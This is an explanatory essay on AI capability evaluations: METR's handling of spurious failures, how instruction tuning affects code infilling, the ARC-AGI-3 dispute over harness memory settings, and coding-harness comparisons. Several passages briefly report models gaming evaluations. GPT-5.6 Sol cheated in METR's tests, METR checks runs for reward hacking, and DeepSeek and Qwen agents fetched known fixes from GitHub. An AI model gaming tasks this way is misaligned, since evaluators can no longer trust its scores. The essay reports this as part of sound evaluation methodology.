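METR had found that tuning on its general development tasks did not help much with AI research tasks. It had no separate development set for the research tasks, so it did less elicitation on them. By METR's definition, a failure is spurious only if the same fix works almost everywhere, so an evaluator has to try the fix on several kinds of task to know whether a failure qualifies.

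A practical compromise is to repair a random sample of the failures that look spurious and use the results to estimate the rest. If 10 of 20 repairs turn a failure into a success, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 27% to 73%. That range is wide, but it is based on actual repairs. The evaluator also has to report how long each repair took, since a repair that fails after a day might succeed after a week.

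In November 2025, METR measured the effect of spurious failures caused by broken tasks. Its staff read many failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and found that some tasks had ambiguous descriptions or required something the agent did not have. Removing seven of these tasks raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a small change compared with the original 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

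GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28% when METR removed the tasks, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR nevertheless called the procedure highly biased because it had investigated only failed runs. A faulty task can also let a wrong solution pass, and reviewing failed runs doesn't reveal those cases.

METR also relied on OpenAI's help to judge whether it had missed something. OpenAI said it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this independently. Asking the developer is sensible because its staff have usually spent far longer with the model than an outside evaluator has. But developers can share only what they have discovered, and they may not want their model to look dangerous. As a stronger check, METR's guidelines suggest having another team try to beat the score.

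### When post-training lowers a score

Post-training raised scores in the GPT-4 experiment, but it can also lower them. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further on pairs of instructions and responses. The tuned versions usually scored lower on code infilling, in which a model receives the code before and after a gap and has to supply what is missing. They scored higher on code completion, in which a model writes a function from its opening lines and a description. Chang and colleagues call the drop in infilling scores the instruction-tuning tax.

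The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. All eight differences are statistically significant.

| Benchmark | 14B base | 14B tuned | 32B base | 32B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFIM (infilling) | 62.9 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| HumanEval Infilling | 73.3 | 54.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| ClassEval (infilling one line) | 82.5 | 78.8 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| BigCodeBench (completion) | 51.8 | 57.5 | 54.6 | 59.9 |

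Tuning does not always make infilling worse. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 43.4% to 61.9% on HumanEval Infilling after tuning. Chang and colleagues also tuned a 7B base model themselves and tested it at 12 points during tuning. It generally got better at following instructions and worse at infilling. Because all 12 versions came from the same base model, the tuning probably caused the decline.

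It is less clear that the tuned models lost the ability to fill gaps. Both versions received the prompt format that base models learn in their initial training, with special markers around the code before and after the gap. Tuned models often write extra code around the missing piece, which can break a program even if the piece itself is right. Chang and colleagues cleaned up the outputs but could not guarantee they had caught every formatting error. On ClassEval, a line also had to match the original exactly, so a different line that had the same effect counted as wrong.

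As a capability control, the researchers could have asked the tuned models, in ordinary words, to return only the missing code. If that restored the scores, the failures would be spurious by METR's definition. The results for DeepSeek-Coder-33B suggest spurious failures. After tuning, its score on SAFIM fell from 64.3% to 11.0%, while its score on ClassEval infilling barely changed, from 79.9% to 79.5%. A format mismatch seems a more likely explanation than a sudden inability to fill gaps in one benchmark.

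The results for individual tasks also show that testing only one version of a model may miss some of what it can do. Of SAFIM's 17,720 tasks, the 14B base model solved 2,292 that the tuned version failed, and the tuned version solved 952 that the base model failed. Evaluators who follow METR's advice to use the highest-scoring version therefore need to choose that version separately for each kind of task. A base model may be the better choice for infilling, where the surrounding code indicates what is needed, but a very poor one for the agent tasks in METR's experiment, which require following instructions over many steps.

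### What METR does now

METR still separates development from testing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small development set, choose a harness and make adjustments to remove spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they check for reward hacking and for runs that needed more tokens, and several people review the suspicious cases. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

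METR's current process is simpler than the 2024 guidelines. METR still repairs faulty tasks and restarts runs when its systems break, but its description of the process has no step where someone reads every failed test run and patches the spurious failures one by one. Without that step, evaluators do less work and have less room to adjust a score after seeing it, but a spurious failure that first appears on the test set may stay in the results. Repeated runs reduce this risk for intermittent faults, since an agent that crashes in two of six attempts can still succeed in the other four.

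For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness, but the cheating described earlier still kept METR from measuring the model's time horizon reliably. METR believes that a harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR counts runs with cheating as failures, but if a general change in wording would stop the cheating, those runs resemble spurious failures. In that case, METR's 2024 guidelines would have the evaluator fix the prompt and rerun them.

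The newest tasks will make failures harder to classify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe METR's November 2026 update and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An evaluator who suspects a bad prompt in a coding task can change it and rerun the tests within hours, but in the evaluation-design task, every attempted fix produces new designs that METR's researchers have to read and score.

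## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute over memory settings

METR's basic elicitation includes a way for the model to manage long tasks, because a model can work only from the text its harness sends it. In July 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, disagreed about how much of this help a fair test should give. OpenAI had turned on two memory settings and nearly tripled its model's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's collection of unfamiliar puzzle games.

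### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn a new game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules the player should have learned in the earlier ones. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed it the first time they saw it.

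The score measures how efficiently a model acts compared with people. For each completed level, it is roughly:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the upper median number of actions among people who completed the level. A model that takes 2h actions gets 25% for the level. Unfinished levels score zero, and the official harness stops a model that uses five times the human median. Later levels count for more, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

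The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its official scores, and another 55 reserved for a competition. When it came out in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games.

### What the official harness discarded

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI still thought this was oddly low, because the same model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that the company's staff found when they examined the model's attempts.

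First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 grids. One level in a public game takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

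OpenAI built a version of the harness that keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation (retained reasoning) and summarises a conversation that grows too long instead of cutting off the beginning (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With OpenAI's version, it scored 38.3% and produced about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

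Because the formula squares efficiency, a model could roughly triple its score by finishing the same levels with about 41% fewer actions. Completing more levels probably contributed to the gain too. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new harness.

The 38.3% should be compared with the 13.3%, since both scores come from the public games. OpenAI did not report a semi-private score with the new settings. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy, as of November 2026, calls them harder. The official scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent with the paper. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones.

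### Two changes, one result

OpenAI presents the settings as successive improvements. With its reasoning retained, the model thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction then helped it keep what it had learned over longer runs. This suggests that OpenAI first tried retained reasoning on its own, but the company published a score only for the two settings together.

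Separating the effects of retained reasoning and compaction would require testing four conditions: neither setting, each one alone, and both. With results only for neither and both, nobody can tell how much of the 25-point gain, or of the token savings, came from each setting. The model might have scored 33% with retained reasoning alone, leaving little for compaction to add. Or it might have scored only 15% with either setting alone, with most of the gain coming from the combination. The second possibility is plausible because retained reasoning fills the context faster, so a harness that cuts off old messages would delete the early moves sooner.

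The new harness also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two nearly equivalent because most of the text is grids, which use about one token per character. The harness also used OpenAI's newer API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. These smaller changes seem less likely to have affected the results, but the comparison cannot rule out that they did.

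### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize designed its harness to be bare because it wants to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. A custom harness can contain a lot of its designers' problem-solving. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

In a fairer trial, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. This too is reason for caution, because a strategy that works for some games and fails completely on others is weak evidence of how a model would deal with a new one.

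Other developers have since reported very high scores with their own harnesses. A forum comment by westurner quotes the makers of one, Schema, as reporting 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with Opus 4.8. So GPT-5.6 Sol could score higher than 38.3% with help, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the solution came from the harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 and compares it with the model's official 30.16%. The official figure comes from the semi-private games, which outside developers cannot normally use.

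Retained reasoning and compaction are much harder to object to, because neither contains knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every API user. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but is acceptable if testers report the settings and cost clearly. Similarly, under METR's guidelines, failures that these settings fix would probably count as spurious, but an evaluator could not supply a hint about one puzzle.

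ARC Prize had also anticipated the memory problem. It warned in its paper that a rolling window of grids quickly exhausts a model's context, and predicted that the best general ideas from custom harnesses would end up behind the companies' APIs. The Duke harness let Opus 4.6 run Python code to look up its earlier actions, yet ARC Prize took the model's success with it as evidence that the official test's format was not holding models back. The result shows that the model could read the grids, but not that it could manage without the extra memory.

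Forgetting can also look like poor reasoning. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's study of 160 replays and reasoning traces, concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its observations into a theory. In one game, the model identified the mirror effect key to the puzzle but went on considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that cannot see its earlier reasoning might well keep reopening questions it had settled. Opus 4.7 more often committed to a wrong theory and acted on it, which forgetting explains less well. ARC Prize would have had to rerun GPT-5.5 with its reasoning retained to find out how much of the model's trouble came from the harness.

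### GPT-6 Astra under two conditions

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for both kinds of harness and announces that the leaderboard will report both from then on. In the "Standard" harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations with the features its developer designed for it. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it replies.

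| Reasoning effort | Score (%): standard | Score (%): provider's | Cost ($ thousand): standard | Cost ($ thousand): provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The harness made more difference than the effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the provider's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. The provider's harness also cost less at every setting. Even when Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in the provider's.

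Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only three in the provider's. Scores in the provider's harness were so close to 100% that they had almost no room to improve, so the small difference does not show that reasoning stops mattering once a model has a good memory. Effort might still change scores on harder games.

The bottom row helps distinguish the effects of the two settings, which OpenAI did not test separately. Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with effort set to "none". If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the harness had no reasoning to retain, so most of the gain must have come from compaction or some other part of the provider's harness. The same may not be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI ran at maximum effort, because it had plenty of reasoning to lose.

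Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort reasons privately and loses the result. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation. Its policy is to run each configuration only once, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

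### What each harness measures

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness supplies everything a model needs to solve each game and leaves the model to choose what to write down. The score therefore reflects both how well the model figures out the game and how well it writes notes for later steps, when its earlier reasoning is no longer available. The people who set the human baseline did not need to take good notes, because they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next.

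OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so they may have had little practice at writing such notes. A low score in the standard harness might therefore mean that a model fails to infer how much it should record. That would be a failure of instruction handling and only weak evidence of whether the model can solve puzzles. ARC Prize's prompt ends by stating that the model's entire reply will be carried to the next turn, but gives no advice on what to put in it.

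The provider's harness comes closer to measuring capability, since it removes an obstacle unrelated to the games. It is also closer to default behaviour in ChatGPT and Codex, where OpenAI uses the same memory settings. But the score depends on both the model and its developer's memory software, so another company's model could score lower because of poorer summaries.

Every score depends partly on the software that sends the model the grids and carries out its moves. The standard harness is still useful for comparing how well different models perform under the same sparse conditions. But the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do, since anyone with API access can turn on the settings that produced it.

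### How the choice changes the ranking

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Five days after Opus 5's release, OpenAI published a score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder reported that the model had overtaken Opus 5.

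The published figures don't show which model was ahead, because the 38.3% and the 30.2% come from different games. If the new settings multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public one, it would reach about 22%, still behind Opus 5. If they added the same 25 points, it would reach about 33% and pass Opus 5. Opus 5 might also have gained from memory settings of its own. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that ARC Prize ran Opus 5 only at high effort because the testing window was short, while GPT-5.6 Sol's scores come from maximum effort.

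The Decoder also asked whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, the two companies' models would have been tested with different API features, even though the harness was nominally the same.

The same prompt can affect different companies' models differently. In June 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT and Gemini models had been answering its original prompt with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while the other models wrote out their reasoning in their replies, which then served as notes. ARC Prize changed the prompt to say that the reply would be carried forward, but did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Harding and Sharadin's objection to fixed prompts applies here too.

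By November 2026, the best models scored close to 100% on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.4%. The list mixes scores from the standard harness and the provider's harness without labelling them. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result in the provider's harness, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the standard one. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared those two numbers directly. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is still a very large gain and cannot be explained by the change of harness.

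The choice of harness also reverses the ranking of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's model therefore leads by about nine points in that harness, while OpenAI's leads by about two on the *Results* page.

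GPT-6.2's two-point lead is weak evidence that it is better at the games, because the scores come from single runs and are near the top of the scale. Fable 5.2's nine-point lead may come from better puzzle-solving or from better notes. An evaluator could test which by stopping both models partway through a game, giving them the same notes, and comparing how they play from there.

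## Coding agents run in different harnesses

The memory settings mattered so much in ARC-AGI-3 because the standard harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's models normally keep. Coding harnesses tend to differ in less drastic ways, such as their tools for editing files, the length of their instructions and what they do when a conversation gets too long. Companies still advertise them as a way to get better scores from the same model. Testing that claim requires running the same model in different harnesses. If the models differ too, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes in its survey of harness source code, the difference in scores could come from the model. Researchers have made many comparisons in which only the harness changes, with results ranging from almost no effect to nearly double the score.

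### Claude Code and Codex against simpler harnesses

METR measures most models in two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspected that this understated what the models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex and optimised them for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, which METR also used for DeepSeek-V3, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, then other copies propose and rate several actions at each step. Codex is a loop like ReAct with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the main agent can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code both give the model much more elaborate instructions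 than METR's harnesses do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR compared the harnesses by time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and not how long it can work. As METR explained in a March 2026 post on its statistical model, it fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here, t is the time a task takes a human expert, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. If h were 320 minutes and β were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of completing an 80-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a task of about 21 hours.

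In January 2026, METR estimated time horizons of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (interval 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (interval 117 to 480). A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The intervals are wide mainly because a different choice of tasks could have given quite different results. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more.

METR found that two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, did not do better than its own, ReAct and Triframe. It had already run Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so for comparison it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It then used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

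METR looked for technical faults in tasks where Claude Code and Codex had fallen far behind, and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. This search could only help the two products. METR also repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the stronger of its own two harnesses for that model. METR used the general GPT-5 model instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work better in Codex. It doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be large. People also usually supervise these products, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with an offer such as "If you want, I can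 also commit these changes to git," although there was no user to reply.

The statistical method may also have hidden a real difference. METR normally resamples each agent's results separately, which is less precise than a paired analysis. When METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect, with confidence intervals that almost completely overlapped. Yet in a paired test across the same tasks, o3 succeeded significantly more often in Vivaria. On METR's larger task set, o3's horizons in the two systems were nearly equal, so even a significant difference may not carry over to other tasks.

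### What 50 tasks can show

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Two models each attempted 50 command-line tasks once in every harness, for a total of 300 runs. The last column gives the total tokens an agent used, including those spent on failed tasks, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens per solved task |
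|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose | 48 | 28,142 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 841,201 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenCode | 50 | 1,147,740 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Goose | 38 | 36,950 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | OpenHands-SDK | 46 | 843,286 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode | 46 | 1,546,977 |

With the same model, pass rates differ between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks. METR's gain from improving GPT-4's harness in 2024 was also 8 points and was statistically uncertain. With MiniMax, the 95% interval for the difference between Goose and OpenCode runs from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. With Qwen, it runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 points in Goose's.

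Neither interval shows that the harness has no effect. An interval contains the differences that fit the data reasonably well, and a gap of 12 points would matter to anyone choosing a harness. To show that the effect is negligible, the whole interval would have to lie within a few points of zero, and an interval that narrow requires many more tasks.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified can detect only a large difference between harnesses. Two runs on these tasks typically disagree on about six, and only those six can show which harness is better. If the harness made no difference, each harness would be equally likely to win each of the six, and the chance of either one winning them all would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The chance of either one winning at least five would be 22%. A harness would therefore have to win all six, a lead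 of 13 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Harnesses with the same overall pass rate can also differ on particular kinds of task. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK had equal overall pass rates in the Vats and Golev experiment, but on tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK passed 11 of 16 runs (69%) and OpenCode passed 6 of 16 (38%). This difference could be due to chance, because the number of runs is small and this was the most striking of eight categories. It should be tested on new tasks.

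### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

A model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a score difference between harnesses means little unless we know how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han measured this variation by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. They also blocked internet access after finding that 71% of early runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the known fix from GitHub.

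On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same setup changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted up to 445 other tasks, which allowed tighter estimates. In eight of 12 comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% interval excluded any difference greater than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. That interval also includes zero, but it is narrow enough to show that the average difference is small.

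A single run could have been misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, OpenCode's lead was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

Some larger differences remained. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Whether a developer would choose OpenCode therefore depends on which model and tasks they tested.

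### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Data from Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) show much larger effects. HAL records accuracy and cost for many combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On several benchmarks, it runs models both in a harness made for that benchmark and in the same general harness.

The specialist harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small version of the coding benchmark, and in nine of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. The CORE-Bench result is weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if each comparison were a coin toss. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

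Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed HAL's results for 18 models. They report that changing the harness can make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, and that harnesses explain more of the variation in price and performance than models do. They also found that a harness's effect often depends on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a specialist research harness helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the harness changed.

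These figures conflict with Liu and Han's less than they seem to. Liu and Han compared three mature products, while HAL includes research harnesses of uneven quality, and adding one poor harness to a dataset increases the variation that harnesses explain. The 100-fold figure comes from plots of the best accuracy available at each price in each harness, so such a gap may compare one model in one harness with a different model in another. The regression also accounts for price before it adds either models or harnesses. If expensive models tend to be better, it attributes to price some of the variation that it would otherwise attribute to the model.

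HAL's data can show that the harness affected the score when the same model attempts the same tasks in two harnesses and the difference is too large for chance. They don't show which part of the harness was responsible, because the harnesses differ in many ways at once. They also don't show that specialisation improves scores. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the "specialist" harnesses are quite general in design, and that nearly all the comparisons use the same general harness as the baseline. A better general harness might have erased much of the specialists' lead.

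The clearest case is CORE-Bench Hard, where the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code in place of HAL's specialist harness, CORE-Agent. The HAL team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores:

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |

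*CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's results page, lists only one run for each of these entries, but a lead of 36 points is 16 tasks out of 45, far more than the usual difference between reruns. Opus 4.1 solved only four more tasks with CORE-Agent, which could be chance. The HAL team later raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95% by correcting grading errors, but that figure isn't comparable with the 42%, which the team did not recheck in the same way.

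METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop. This suggests that Claude Code isn't an exceptionally good harness for the model and that CORE-Agent may have held it back. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, another HAL page, lists a score of 33% in HAL's general harness, which uses the same software library as CORE-Agent. The HAL team hypothesizes that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without those instructions would test the second hypothesis.

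### The cost of a solved task

Vats and Golev found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40 between Goose and OpenCode, but the way tokens were counted may explain part of this difference. Goose with Qwen averaged about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. Goose's figure is very low for a harness that loads a list of the project's files at the start, because harnesses normally resend the earlier conversation to the model on every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a single field reported by the harness, but added up input, output and cached tokens for the other two harnesses. They consider the ratio robust but list differences in token accounting among its possible causes.

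Liu and Han found smaller differences when they priced every run from its own token counts. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Three attempts in OpenCode cost less than one in Claude Code, so a user with a reliable way to check the answers would probably do better retrying in OpenCode.

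The cost depends on how much text the harness sends at each step and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because the growing conversation is sent again at each step, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though it is the lightest harness.

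Token counts are also a poor guide to cost. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and most of what a coding harness sends is earlier conversation. The discounted rate was 29% of the normal price for GLM's provider and 3% for DeepSeek's. HAL's published costs omit this discount, so they overstate the cost of a harness that repeatedly sends a long history.

### When a harness matters

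Swapping one well-made coding harness for another often changes the pass rate very little. The swap matters more when the new harness lacks something the model learned to rely on in training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. The fine-tuned models may have learned habits, such as a particular way of calling tools, that failed in the new harness. Under METR's 2024 definition, such failures would be spurious if restoring the familiar tool format fixed them across tasks.

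A poor connection between harness and benchmark can have a similar effect. In another experiment that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Harness design also matters more under a tight budget. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B seems to come from a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This increase fits the explanation but is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

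By contrast, extra tokens made little difference to Opus 4.5 in METR's test, probably because 8 million were already enough for most tasks it could do. Overflowing the context also doesn't always make a model fail a task it would otherwise have solved. In Mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens a conversation, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on hard tasks overflowed the model's context, but the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses.

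*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general-assistant questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point gap was the largest in the experiment. Starace had preregistered the prediction that better models would need less help from a harness, and that the strongest of the three Anthropic models would therefore have the smallest gap among them. Opus 4.7's gap shrinks to 14 points if runs that hit a software fault count as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the gap can't be attributed to planning alone. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a harness with its own planning stage unusually helpful.

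### When the harness does part of the task

A harness can also raise a score by supplying knowledge about the task. Some harnesses provide general tools, such as a file editor, that would help with almost any programming job. CORE-Agent is more specialized, with prompts written for reproducing papers. A harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, went furthest. Kapoor and colleagues found that its worked examples included actual questions from the benchmark, and they excluded the harness's results.

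CORE-Agent's prompts are harder to classify because advice for one kind of task falls between the general help that METR's 2024 guidelines allow and the hints they rule out. If a person worked out the right steps and wrote them into the harness, a pass shows only that the model can carry them out. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether finding the method is part of the ability being tested.

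Whether to count a harness's help depends on how the score will be used. A company that will run the same specialist harness every day can reasonably count it, because the company wants to know how the whole system performs. A risk assessor should count help that an attacker could plausibly build. Someone comparing models should give them all the same advice or none, and should not credit a model with a method that came from the harness.

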